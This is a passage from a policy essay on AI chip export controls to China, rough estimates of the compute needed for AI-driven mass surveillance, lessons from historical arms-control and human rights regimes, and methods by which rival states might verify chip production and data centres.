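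Even without the controls, China would probably not have stayed dependent on foreign chips. Its government set ambitious targets for domestic chip production in 2015, years before the controls on AI chips, and it has recently restricted imports of H200s that the United States was willing to license. But the controls probably gave Chinese companies more reason to cooperate with this policy, which they might otherwise have resisted because of the cost.

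The self-sufficiency argument applies much better to chips than to chip-making tools. Refusing to sell China chips increases demand for Huawei's products, while refusing to sell it lithography machines and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Someone who fully accepted Huang's argument could still support strict controls on tools.

Rhodium Group estimated how much American policy could change the compute gap between the United States and Chinese companies by 2030. In one scenario, the Trump administration makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures are ratios of American compute to the compute Chinese companies could obtain from all sources.

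| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on rented chips | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030, American policy makes a large difference if Chinese factories struggle and a fairly small one if they succeed. This matters for Huang's argument because, if strict enforcement caused Chinese production to grow quickly and a deal would have kept it slow, the United States would have the same fivefold lead under either policy.

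Strict enforcement would still give the United States a much larger lead in 2027. The value of that lead depends on how much the next few years matter. Anthropic and others who want tighter controls think those years matter enormously, because AI may soon be able to design its own successors without human help. Someone who expects slower progress has more reason to care about the lead in 2030. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

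### How many chips would it take to read everyone's messages?

Slowing China's AI companies would protect Chinese citizens from surveillance only if the police were short of computing power. A rough calculation suggests that they need not be. Suppose a government wanted an AI model to read everything that 1 billion people said and wrote, and assume the following:

- Each person produces 20,000 *tokens* a day. A token is a word or part of one, and 20,000 is roughly what a talkative day of speech and messages might contain.
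- The model uses 30 billion parameters to process each token, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-R1 does.
- Each parameter requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition.
- A chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an H100 does on 16-bit numbers, but achieves only 30 percent of that in practice.

The people would produce 2 × 10¹³ tokens a day. The work of reading them would be:

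*2 × 10¹³ tokens × 30 billion parameters × 2 operations = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations a day*

Each chip could contribute:

*10¹⁵ operations × 86,400 seconds × 0.3 = 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day*

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 46,000 chips.

A government could manage with far fewer chips by filtering. If a small model with 1 billion parameters screened everything and passed a tenth of it to the larger model, the small model would need about 1,500 chips and the larger one about 4,600, for a total of roughly 6,200. The filter would miss some things, but most of what people say is about everyday matters that wouldn't need further analysis.

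| Chinese chips | H100-equivalents | Share needed to read everything | Share needed with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 57% | 8% |
| Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026 | About 690,000 | 7% | 1% |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 880,000 | 5% | 0.7% |

The sales figure comes from Cottier and Bye's count of 907,000 chips. The table leaves out every American chip that China has bought, smuggled or rented. Even if each chip cost $40,000, the price Epoch assumes for Nvidia's much faster B300, Nvidia's licensed sales to China in a single quarter of 2026 would amount to 60,000 chips. The licences exclude police and military users, but China could give the licensed chips to its companies and use Huawei's chips for surveillance.

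Money would not be a serious obstacle either. Epoch puts the cost of the Horinger site at $6.4 billion. At that rate, enough capacity to read everything would cost about $3.7 billion, and the filtered version about $500 million. Adrian Zenz calculated that China spent roughly $200 billion on domestic security in 2017.

Processing this much text is no longer unusual. According to a headline on the Chinese business site Yicai (2026), a single DeepSeek product uses 92 trillion tokens a day, more than four times as many as the surveillance example. That figure overstates the work involved, because DeepSeek's systems often reuse earlier results for repeated text, whereas the conversations under surveillance would be mostly new. But it suggests that a Chinese company could build the necessary system.

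The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A model with ten times as many parameters would need about 460,000 chips, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. A model that reread each person's recent history every day to put new remarks in context would also need about that many. But a government that read only typed messages might have a tenth as much text to process, and better software could further reduce the number of chips needed.

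A chip shortage would mainly limit the use of AI to analyze video. If 100 million cameras each sent one picture a second to the same model, and each picture took 250 tokens to describe, the government would need about 5 million chips, several times as many as Huawei makes in a year. At one picture a minute, it would need only about 83,000. The controls could therefore make it harder for the government to use AI to follow and interpret what everyone is doing at every moment. They would have little effect on ordinary facial recognition, which uses far smaller models and was already widespread in China before the 2022 controls.

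Other shortages, of recordings and of police, would probably limit surveillance first. Most private conversation happens out of range of any microphone the state controls, so the state would need a way to record it. The police would also have to investigate everyone the model flagged, including about 10 million innocent people if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the population.

American prosecutors alleged in an indictment that China's military sought smuggled Nvidia chips partly for "advanced AI surveillance tools" (Fortune 2025). This is decent evidence that better chips are useful for surveillance, but not that surveillance depends on them. To prevent the system in the example, exporters would have to deprive China of well over 90% of its AI chips, including those it makes itself. Even then, a government that feared its own people could give the police priority for the remaining chips.

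The human rights case for chip controls is therefore weak for text surveillance. It is stronger for tools that would need much more computing power or much better models than China has, such as constant interpretation of video or the highly persuasive AI companions that Amodei fears. Those tools may never work as well as he expects. If they do, a delay of a year or two could be valuable, provided the time was used to agree on limits.

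### Why a military lead is different

Surveillance needs only enough computing power to read all the text a population produces. Beyond that, more chips add little, and the amount needed falls as models become more efficient. Military competition has no such limit, because what matters is how much one side can do compared with the other. A sixfold disadvantage in computing power that would hardly affect censorship could therefore be very serious for an army.

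If AI systems could search for flaws in an enemy's software or test drone designs, a country with six times its rival's compute could run roughly six times as many of them, or run better ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that this competition over advanced AI is the real purpose of the controls, and that chips are only the means. The surveillance example provides almost no evidence about whether the controls can achieve that purpose.

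The military case still faces Bauschard's objection that nobody has shown a lead in AI would be decisive. Rhodium likewise leaves open whether fully automated AI research would prevent rivals from catching up with the leader.

Anthropic's policy essay *2028* warns both that AI will soon allow repression on an unprecedented scale and that it could alter the balance of power among nations. It calls the existing controls "incredibly successful". The controls have restricted China's compute, but the police in Xinjiang did not need much compute for repression. If the controls protect people from dictatorship, they probably do so indirectly, by keeping repressive states exposed to foreign pressure.

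## What do earlier arms and technology controls teach?

Governments withheld technology from rivals, and signed agreements with them, long before AI. Controls on goods have usually delayed a determined rival without stopping it. Rules about how a state treats its own people have a less consistent record, and have helped most where people inside the country could use them against their own government.

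### CoCom and the submarine propellers

The nearest precedent for today's chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies used it to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. Members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods such as computers and machine tools. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell anything on the strictest list. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Governments checked sales mostly through documents in which buyers stated how they would use the goods and promised not to pass them on.

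Members usually consented to exceptions. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected only 31. American officials objected in 30 of those 31 cases, although American companies had made well over a third of the requests.

The allies agreed to restrict trade for military reasons but disagreed about using the restrictions to punish repression. In July 1978, after a Soviet court convicted the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. A French company won the contract, and Carter reversed his decision the next April. West German officials told the study's researchers that American licences for re-exports should not depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. A coalition that withheld chips to punish repression could expect the same complaint from members that had joined for military reasons.

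CoCom's most famous failure began when a spy ring in the US Navy told Moscow that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes how a Soviet trading organisation then ordered four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, to cut smoother propellers. It placed an order with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, for the computers to guide them. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and worked along nine axes at once. CoCom barred the export of any with more than two, so the companies told their governments that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Japanese officials never noticed that Toshiba had shipped a different model from the one on the licence, and Norway had six officials to oversee all its export licences.

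The sale took place in 1981, and Western governments seem to have learned of it only in 1985. By one account, an employee of a Japanese trading firm wrote to CoCom after failing to blackmail his colleagues. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, from a deal that earned Toshiba about $17 million. The estimates vary so widely that they are little better than guesses, and Soviet engineers were also making submarines quieter on their own. Japan and Norway responded by hiring more licensing staff and toughening their penalties.

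Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down, but it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). If a company keeps the rules while its competitors break them, it loses the sale and the buyer still gets the equipment.

Historians disagree about how far CoCom held the Soviet Union back. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023) credits export controls with a critical role in the West's victory, while Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful. The Pentagon official in charge of the controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet agents had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. These figures conflict, and they come from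 officials with an interest in tighter controls. Leaked KGB records are better evidence of how much controlled technology the Soviets obtained. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* reports that, by the Soviets' own estimate, about 70 percent of the items they acquired from the West in the late 1970s were under export control.

Lind and Mastanduno think the main obstacle was the Soviet economy. Factory managers risked missing their quotas if they tried out a new machine. The managers of one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Chinese companies have no such trouble. They took foreign designs for solar panels and batteries and came to dominate the world market in both. China is also the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas the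 Soviet bloc never accounted for more than a tenth of CoCom members' trade. Controls should therefore be harder to maintain and less effective against China.

However, an embargo on chips can withstand leaks better than the one on milling machines did, and still keep a rival short of compute. Four milling machines could cut quiet propellers for a whole submarine fleet, so a single lapse did lasting harm. A single smuggled AI chip is almost worthless, because a large data centre needs tens of thousands of them, and they would be outdated within a few years. This advantage disappears for surveillance that needs few chips.

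### The nuclear suppliers and India

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries met in London the next year to stop this happening again, and their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The seven included the United States and the Soviet Union, which were rivals but both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb.

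The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, publishes lists of nuclear and dual-use goods and conditions for selling them. A country without recognised nuclear-weapon status may normally buy a reactor or its fuel only if it opens all its nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count material, install cameras and seal containers. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, members filled gaps after each failure. For example, they added the dual-use list in 1992 after discovering how much of Iraq's secret weapons programme had relied on ordinary industrial imports. Even non-members now follow the guidelines, which Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, calls the global standard.

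But the rules are voluntary, and powerful members have set them aside. Russia shipped reactor fuel to India in 2001, although 32 of the 34 members at the time had said this would break Russia's commitments. In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded the group to exempt India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India's promises included separating its civilian reactors from its military ones, admitting inspectors to the civilian ones and not exporting the most sensitive technology. It did not have to give up its weapons or open its military sites. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for disarmament, complained that the United States had strong-armed six governments that opposed the deal.

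The exemption still causes disputes over membership. India and Pakistan have both applied to join, and China argues that India should not get an exception that others cannot. Washington valued a partnership more than a rule when it backed the exemption, and it did the same when it sold chips to the Gulf monarchies. Members of a supplier regime against repression would constantly be tempted to make similar exceptions, since many useful partners repress their critics.

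The nuclear suppliers also had an advantage that chip exporters lack. Inspectors can weigh uranium and trace where it went, but they cannot tell from a chip whether it was used to translate novels or to search for dissidents, at least without its operator's help.

### Three treaties with rivals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It let five countries keep the nuclear weapons they already had but required them to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but violated it and then left. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's model for a ban on superintelligence,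 notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear-armed countries. American and Soviet promises to defend their allies also helped, because they gave countries such as West Germany less reason to build their own weapons.

Inspection under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) worked badly at first. Inspectors visited the sites that Iraq, a member, had declared while it built a weapons programme elsewhere. Since 1997 countries have been able to sign an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The treaty's promise of disarmament has fared worse. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the members' review conference in May 2026 ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Iran was the sticking point this time.

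The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of germ weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the convention and then greatly expanded their programme, hiding much of it in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

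Members later tried to write an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and laboratories. Inspection is hard because a vat that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and the two uses look much the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* draws a parallel with AI, where checking is hard for similar reasons. The Soviet case is a warning against relying on a promise alone, because the Soviet Union made the weapons the convention restricted even though both sides had claimed not to want them.

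The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much better checks. Its members declare their stocks and the factories that handle dangerous chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared sites. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests one reason governments were willing to give up chemical weapons: they are unreliable and hard to control, and conventional weapons can do most of the same jobs. Mass surveillance is far more useful to a ruler who fears losing power, and it is harder to replace.

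Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But the government had kept some back, and in 2017 its aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. Russia then vetoed an extension of the UN inquiry that had blamed Syria. The convention's members later gave the OPCW power to identify culprits and suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for a sarin attack. The inspectors had established the facts, but states had not agreed in advance how to respond to a violation.

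The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on crowds at home. Governments were willing to give up nerve gas altogether, but not a tool of domestic policing. Negotiators of a ban on AI surveillance should expect the same exception, which could permit most of what the ban was meant to prevent.

### The promise of peaceful technology

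The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all promise access to peaceful technology to countries that give up the weapons. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention make similar promises about biology and chemistry. Without these promises, many poorer countries would have had little reason to sign.

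Supplier controls conflict with these promises. The Australia Group, a set of mostly Western exporting countries, has coordinated controls on chemicals and biological equipment since Iraq used poison gas in the 1980s. Iran and other members of the treaties object that they have renounced the weapons, as the treaties require, and still cannot buy the goods. Exporters reply that a right to technology does not oblige any particular seller to supply it, and that a country suspected of cheating has weakened its own claim. Both readings fit the texts, which is why the dispute has lasted for decades. *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) lists peaceful uses among the issues that still divide the nuclear treaty's members.

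In December 2021 the UN General Assembly passed a Chinese resolution, by 78 votes to 53, that urged states to lift undue restrictions on technology for peaceful purposes. A Chinese resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024, called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". China would surely demand a similar clause in any AI treaty. Democracies could easily agree to one for medical software, but it would be very hard to do so for advanced chips, which work equally well for hospitals, armies and police. If democracies want both a treaty and an embargo, they will need to say which chips a member in good standing can buy and who decides when it has lost that standing, since the older treaties left both questions vague.

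### The nuclear taboo and the landmine ban

Norms can restrain governments even without inspectors. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald used archives, memoirs and interviews to compare the atomic bombing of Japan with the American decisions not to use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Fear of retaliation poorly explains the restraint toward Iraq, which could not have retaliated in kind, and Tannenwald found that moral and political objections also mattered. In 1945 few officials had questioned using the bomb. By 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state were complaining of a "tabu" that they would somehow have to destroy. By 1991 American leaders barely considered a nuclear strike.

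The taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker among the public than among officials. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred nuclear weapons when conventional ones would work equally well, and about half did when nuclear weapons were twice as likely to succeed. This suggests that many people treat the taboo as one consideration among several, although answering a survey is very different from ordering an attack.

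A taboo on AI repression would be harder to sustain than the nuclear taboo. If a government used a nuclear weapon, the whole world would know within hours. A police force can secretly add one camera, one database and one model at a time, and no single step obviously turns policing into totalitarianism. A dictator also has a reason to spy on critics every day, while a nuclear power seldom has an occasion to use the bomb.

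The landmine ban shows how a norm spreads. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out three stages in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998):

1. *Emergence.* Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few governments that a practice is unacceptable.
2. *Cascade.* After a tipping point, often when about a third of the world's states have joined, others follow quickly. Many do so for the sake of their reputation, even without much pressure at home.
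3. *Internalisation.* Officials take the norm for granted, and armies and lawyers build it into their routines.

Six organisations began an international campaign against anti-personnel mines in 1992. Campaigners could easily make their case with photographs of children who had lost legs, and army officers admitted that the mines were of limited use. By May 1997 about 60 states, close to a third of the world's total, supported a ban, and that December more than 120 signed the treaty. Legal trade in the mines almost ended, and the treaty's members have destroyed more than 50 million of them. Even the United States, which never joined, mostly stopped using them for decades.

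Finnemore and Sikkink add that the tipping point depends on which states have joined as well as how many. A norm needs the support of *critical states*, meaning those without which it would fail in its purpose. The landmine campaign could succeed without the United States, Russia and China because most victims lived in other countries. It would be hard for a norm against AI repression to succeed without China, where the danger is greatest and where many of the tools originate.

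The norm against AI-enabled totalitarianism is still at the emerging stage. All of UNESCO's members have endorsed a sentence against AI mass surveillance, but few governments have given anything up to uphold the norm. A cascade, in which adoption spreads quickly, would need about 65 states, and in 2022 the UN Human Rights Council refused to debate Xinjiang. AI surveillance also lacks an image as powerful as a child who has lost a leg to a landmine, because someone who keeps quiet in case AI is monitoring them looks like anyone else.

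The third stage may not be permanent. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members of the landmine treaty that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) withdrew, all by early 2026. These democracies have good human rights records and had kept the norm for years, but they dropped it when they felt threatened. Democracies that renounced some uses of AI might do the same.

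### Helsinki and South Africa

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is one of the closest precedents for a norm against AI repression. Most arms treaties protect countries from one another, but the act also covered how governments treat their own people. Thirty-five countries signed it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every state in Europe. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept the borders drawn after the Second World War, as well as trade and technology. In return it accepted a principle on human rights and provisions on travel, family reunions and information. The act was not legally binding and created no inspectors or courts. The signatories agreed only to meet again and review how the act was being carried out.

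Soviet leaders published the Helsinki Final Act in full and seem to have thought its human rights clauses harmless. In May 1976 eleven people, including Shcharansky, announced in Moscow that they would monitor whether their government complied with those clauses. Similar groups formed elsewhere in the Soviet Union, and Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia also cited the act. These groups sent reports to Western journalists and diplomats, who raised individual cases at the review meetings. The authorities imprisoned or exiled most of the Moscow group, and the remaining members disbanded it in 1982.

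Helsinki looked more successful by the later 1980s. Western governments had kept raising the cases, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West, released political prisoners and allowed far more people to emigrate. Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the act helped bring down communism by giving dissidents a legitimate cause and a foreign audience. Economic decline and Gorbachev's own choices probably mattered more. But the dissidents are unlikely to have done better without the act, and the West gave up little by signing it, since nobody was planning to move the borders.

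The Helsinki bargain worked as well as it did because the Soviet Union wanted something the West could give. A norm against AI repression would lack that incentive if it offered China nothing it wanted.

The controls on apartheid South Africa are the best example of technology controls aimed at repression. In November 1977, after the activist Steve Biko died in police custody, the UN Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo, its first on a member state. A committee of the council collected reports of violations but relied on governments to investigate them. The United States went further in February 1978, barring sales of American goods to South Africa's army and police. Computers mattered because the state used them to run its racial population register and the pass system that controlled where black people could live and work. The Reagan administration loosened the rule in 1982.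 In 1986 Congress overrode Reagan's veto and banned computer sales to the army, police, prisons and any agency that enforced apartheid. Other buyers could get American computers only if there was a system for checking how the computers were used.

South Africa built its own large arms industry and bought or copied what it could, partly with Israeli help. But it could not easily replace its ageing fighter jets, which hurt it in the war in Angola. The computer ban seems to have had less effect, because the police already had computers and could buy more from Europe and Japan. The government repealed the pass laws in 1986 and released Nelson Mandela in 1990. Strikes, protests, foreign banks' refusal to renew loans and the end of the Cold War contributed to these changes, and nobody can isolate the effect of the embargoes.

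The wording of the 1986 law is still useful because it named the agencies that carried out repression and banned computer sales to them, whatever the computer's speed, while ordinary businesses could keep buying. Today's chip rules mostly set speed thresholds instead, which a police force can avoid by buying slower chips. But South Africa was a medium-sized economy that depended on imports, and few governments were willing to defend apartheid in public, whereas China makes its own cameras and AI chips, and many governments defend its record. The South African model suits a country such as Myanmar much better, provided that China does not supply it instead.

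### Do human rights treaties change behaviour?

Single cases can mislead, so researchers have also compared many countries. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) covered 166 countries over nearly four decades, measuring genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. She compared countries that had and had not ratified the relevant treaties, allowing for differences such as wealth and war. Countries that had ratified rarely behaved better than those that had not, and sometimes behaved worse. She argued that governments earn praise for ratifying whether or not they change anything, and that this praise may reduce the pressure on them to change.

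Hathaway's method had trouble separating the effects of a treaty from the reasons for joining it. If governments ratify when they are being criticised for torture, ratification will correlate with torture even if the treaty doesn't cause it. Beth Simmons tried to deal with this in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) by using factors such as how many countries in the region had ratified, which should influence a government's decision to join but not directly affect how its police treat prisoners. This assumption is debatable, since neighbours can influence both. She found that treaties did improve some practices, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in stable democracies usually have other protections, and people in stable autocracies can't do much with a treaty. The countries in between have judges who might listen, lawyers who can sue and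 opposition groups that can organise around the government's promise.

In *Justice Lost!* (2007), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found that ratifying human rights treaties did not improve the conduct of highly repressive states, even many years later. China ratified the UN convention against torture in 1988. When a UN expert was finally able to visit in 2005, he concluded that torture was declining in the cities but remained widespread.

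Later work suggests that the early studies were too pessimistic on average. Most of them measured repression by scoring the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014) that the writers of these reports had become stricter and better informed, so the same conduct earned a worse score in 2000 than in 1980. Many countries ratified treaties during those years, so stricter reporting could make the treaties look harmful. When Fariss corrected for this, countries that had ratified the torture convention tended to treat people better than those that had not. Other researchers dispute the correction, and the result is a correlation, but it weakens Hathaway's most troubling finding.

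None of these studies measured mass surveillance, which would be harder to score than torture because its victims often don't know about it. Judging from their evidence, a treaty against AI repression would probably help most in weak democracies that buy surveillance systems abroad and still have courts and newspapers. It would probably do little in China while the government there remained secure.

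### Features that went with success

Four features recur in the precedents that worked better: few suppliers, objects that outsiders can see, a danger both sides fear, and domestic groups able to use the rule.

| | Few suppliers | Visible objects | Mutual danger | Domestic groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | At first | Partly | No | No | Some delay |
| Nuclear treaty and suppliers | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Few | Nine nuclear states |
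| Biological weapons | No | No | Partly | No | Huge Soviet breach |
| Chemical weapons | No | Partly | Partly | Few | Declared stocks gone, attacks in Syria |
| Landmines | No | Yes | No | Yes | Trade almost ended, later withdrawals |
| Helsinki | Not relevant | Arrests only | No | Yes | Slow and uncertain gains |
| South Africa | Fairly few | Partly | No | Yes | Higher costs for the regime |
| *AI chip controls* | Yes | Large data centres | Disputed | No | |
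| *Norm against AI repression* | No | Few | No | In some countries | |

Seven cases cannot prove that these features caused the results, and some entries in the table are matters of judgement. Some comparisons are still informative. The nuclear rules had three of the features and have lasted longest. The biological convention shows that a common interest achieves little when nobody can check compliance. The landmine case shows that a norm can spread even with many suppliers and no mutual danger, though most armies could do without landmines.

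Chip controls are in a fairly strong position because few companies make the chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Like CoCom, they lack the rival's cooperation, so they are more likely to delay the rival than to provide a lasting solution. The norm against repression is in a weaker position. It depends mainly on the domestic groups, and AI threatens them more than it threatens any of the other features. The Moscow dissidents could announce their group to foreign reporters because the KGB, despite its informers, had not stopped eleven people from finding one another. A government that could read every message might have stopped them before they met.

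## Could rival states check each other?

If both governments agreed, the United States and China could probably check each other's chip production and largest data centres with existing methods. With a few years' work, they might also be able to check how much computing power each uses to train a model. Neither could reliably check whether the other was using AI to repress its own people, because that would require inspecting the other's police.

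If rival states can't check each other, each has reason to assume the worst. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts that when Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on.

### When inspection endangers the inspected

Inspections could ease a state's fear that its rival will cheat on an agreement, but governments often refuse them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see other things, such as the weak points of a base, which their government could use in an attack. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to catch cheating and still leave the inspected state secure.

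In their model, a state that has promised not to build a weapon decides in each period whether to try secretly. Leaving out a discount for future rewards, an agreement can keep it honest only if:

*(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k*

Here λ is the chance that one period's attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that fails. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

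Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. Monitoring then has to catch at least a third of failed attempts. Raising G, the value of the weapon, to 100 would increase that share to nearly nine in ten. If any monitoring that caught more than half also revealed so much that the other side would be tempted to attack, the two states could agree to control the weapon worth 50 but not the one worth 100.

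Iraq shows how badly inspections can go wrong. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

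The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had a better outcome because negotiators found a way to check compliance without exposing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories either. It later devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

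### Technologies that look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this separation hardest. They compare technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

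Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how widely the technology is used. A civilian nuclear plant can look much like part of a weapons programme, but it is isolated from other military activity, so states have been willing to admit inspectors. Warships are part of a huge maritime industry, but they are easy to recognise from outside. Agreements almost always fail in what they call the "dead zone", where a technology is both hard to distinguish and in use everywhere. For example, the superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, without success. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

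Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. But they studied finished weapons, not components such as microprocessors, and the parts of an AI programme differ a lot on the same scales.

| What a rival would check | Telling permitted from forbidden | What else the check could expose | State of the methods in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Fairly easy | Manufacturing secrets | Known, but not in use for this purpose |
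| Large data centres | Easy to find, hard to see what they do | Military and commercial capacity | Satellites already find them |
| Location of chips | Fairly easy | Where a state keeps its computing power | Prototypes |
| Size of a training run | Possible with close access | How a company trains its models | Mostly untested |
| Use of a model | Very hard | Private data and state secrets | No reliable method |
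| Domestic surveillance | Very hard | How the rulers protect themselves | Mostly outside evidence |

### From chip factories to training runs

Chip factories are the best place to start inspections because there are so few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a system in which inspectors would record each AI chip as it was made and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. They judge that nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. But the system would not cover the millions of chips already sold, and China would have to admit inspectors to factories it is building to escape American pressure. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

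*Data centres* are recognisable by their cooling equipment. Satellites can reliably find those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In a test, one image-recognition program found every data centre above that size and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

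Sales records help fill the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million.

Small sites could be enough for both surveillance and training. The filtered system for reading a billion people's messages would need about 6,200 chips, which a government could house in a building that satellites might well miss. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 1,000 H100s could reach the proposed superintelligence treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under the treaty, would need about five years. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find nearly all existing chips when the treaty begins, using sales records, electricity use,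 informants and short-notice inspections.

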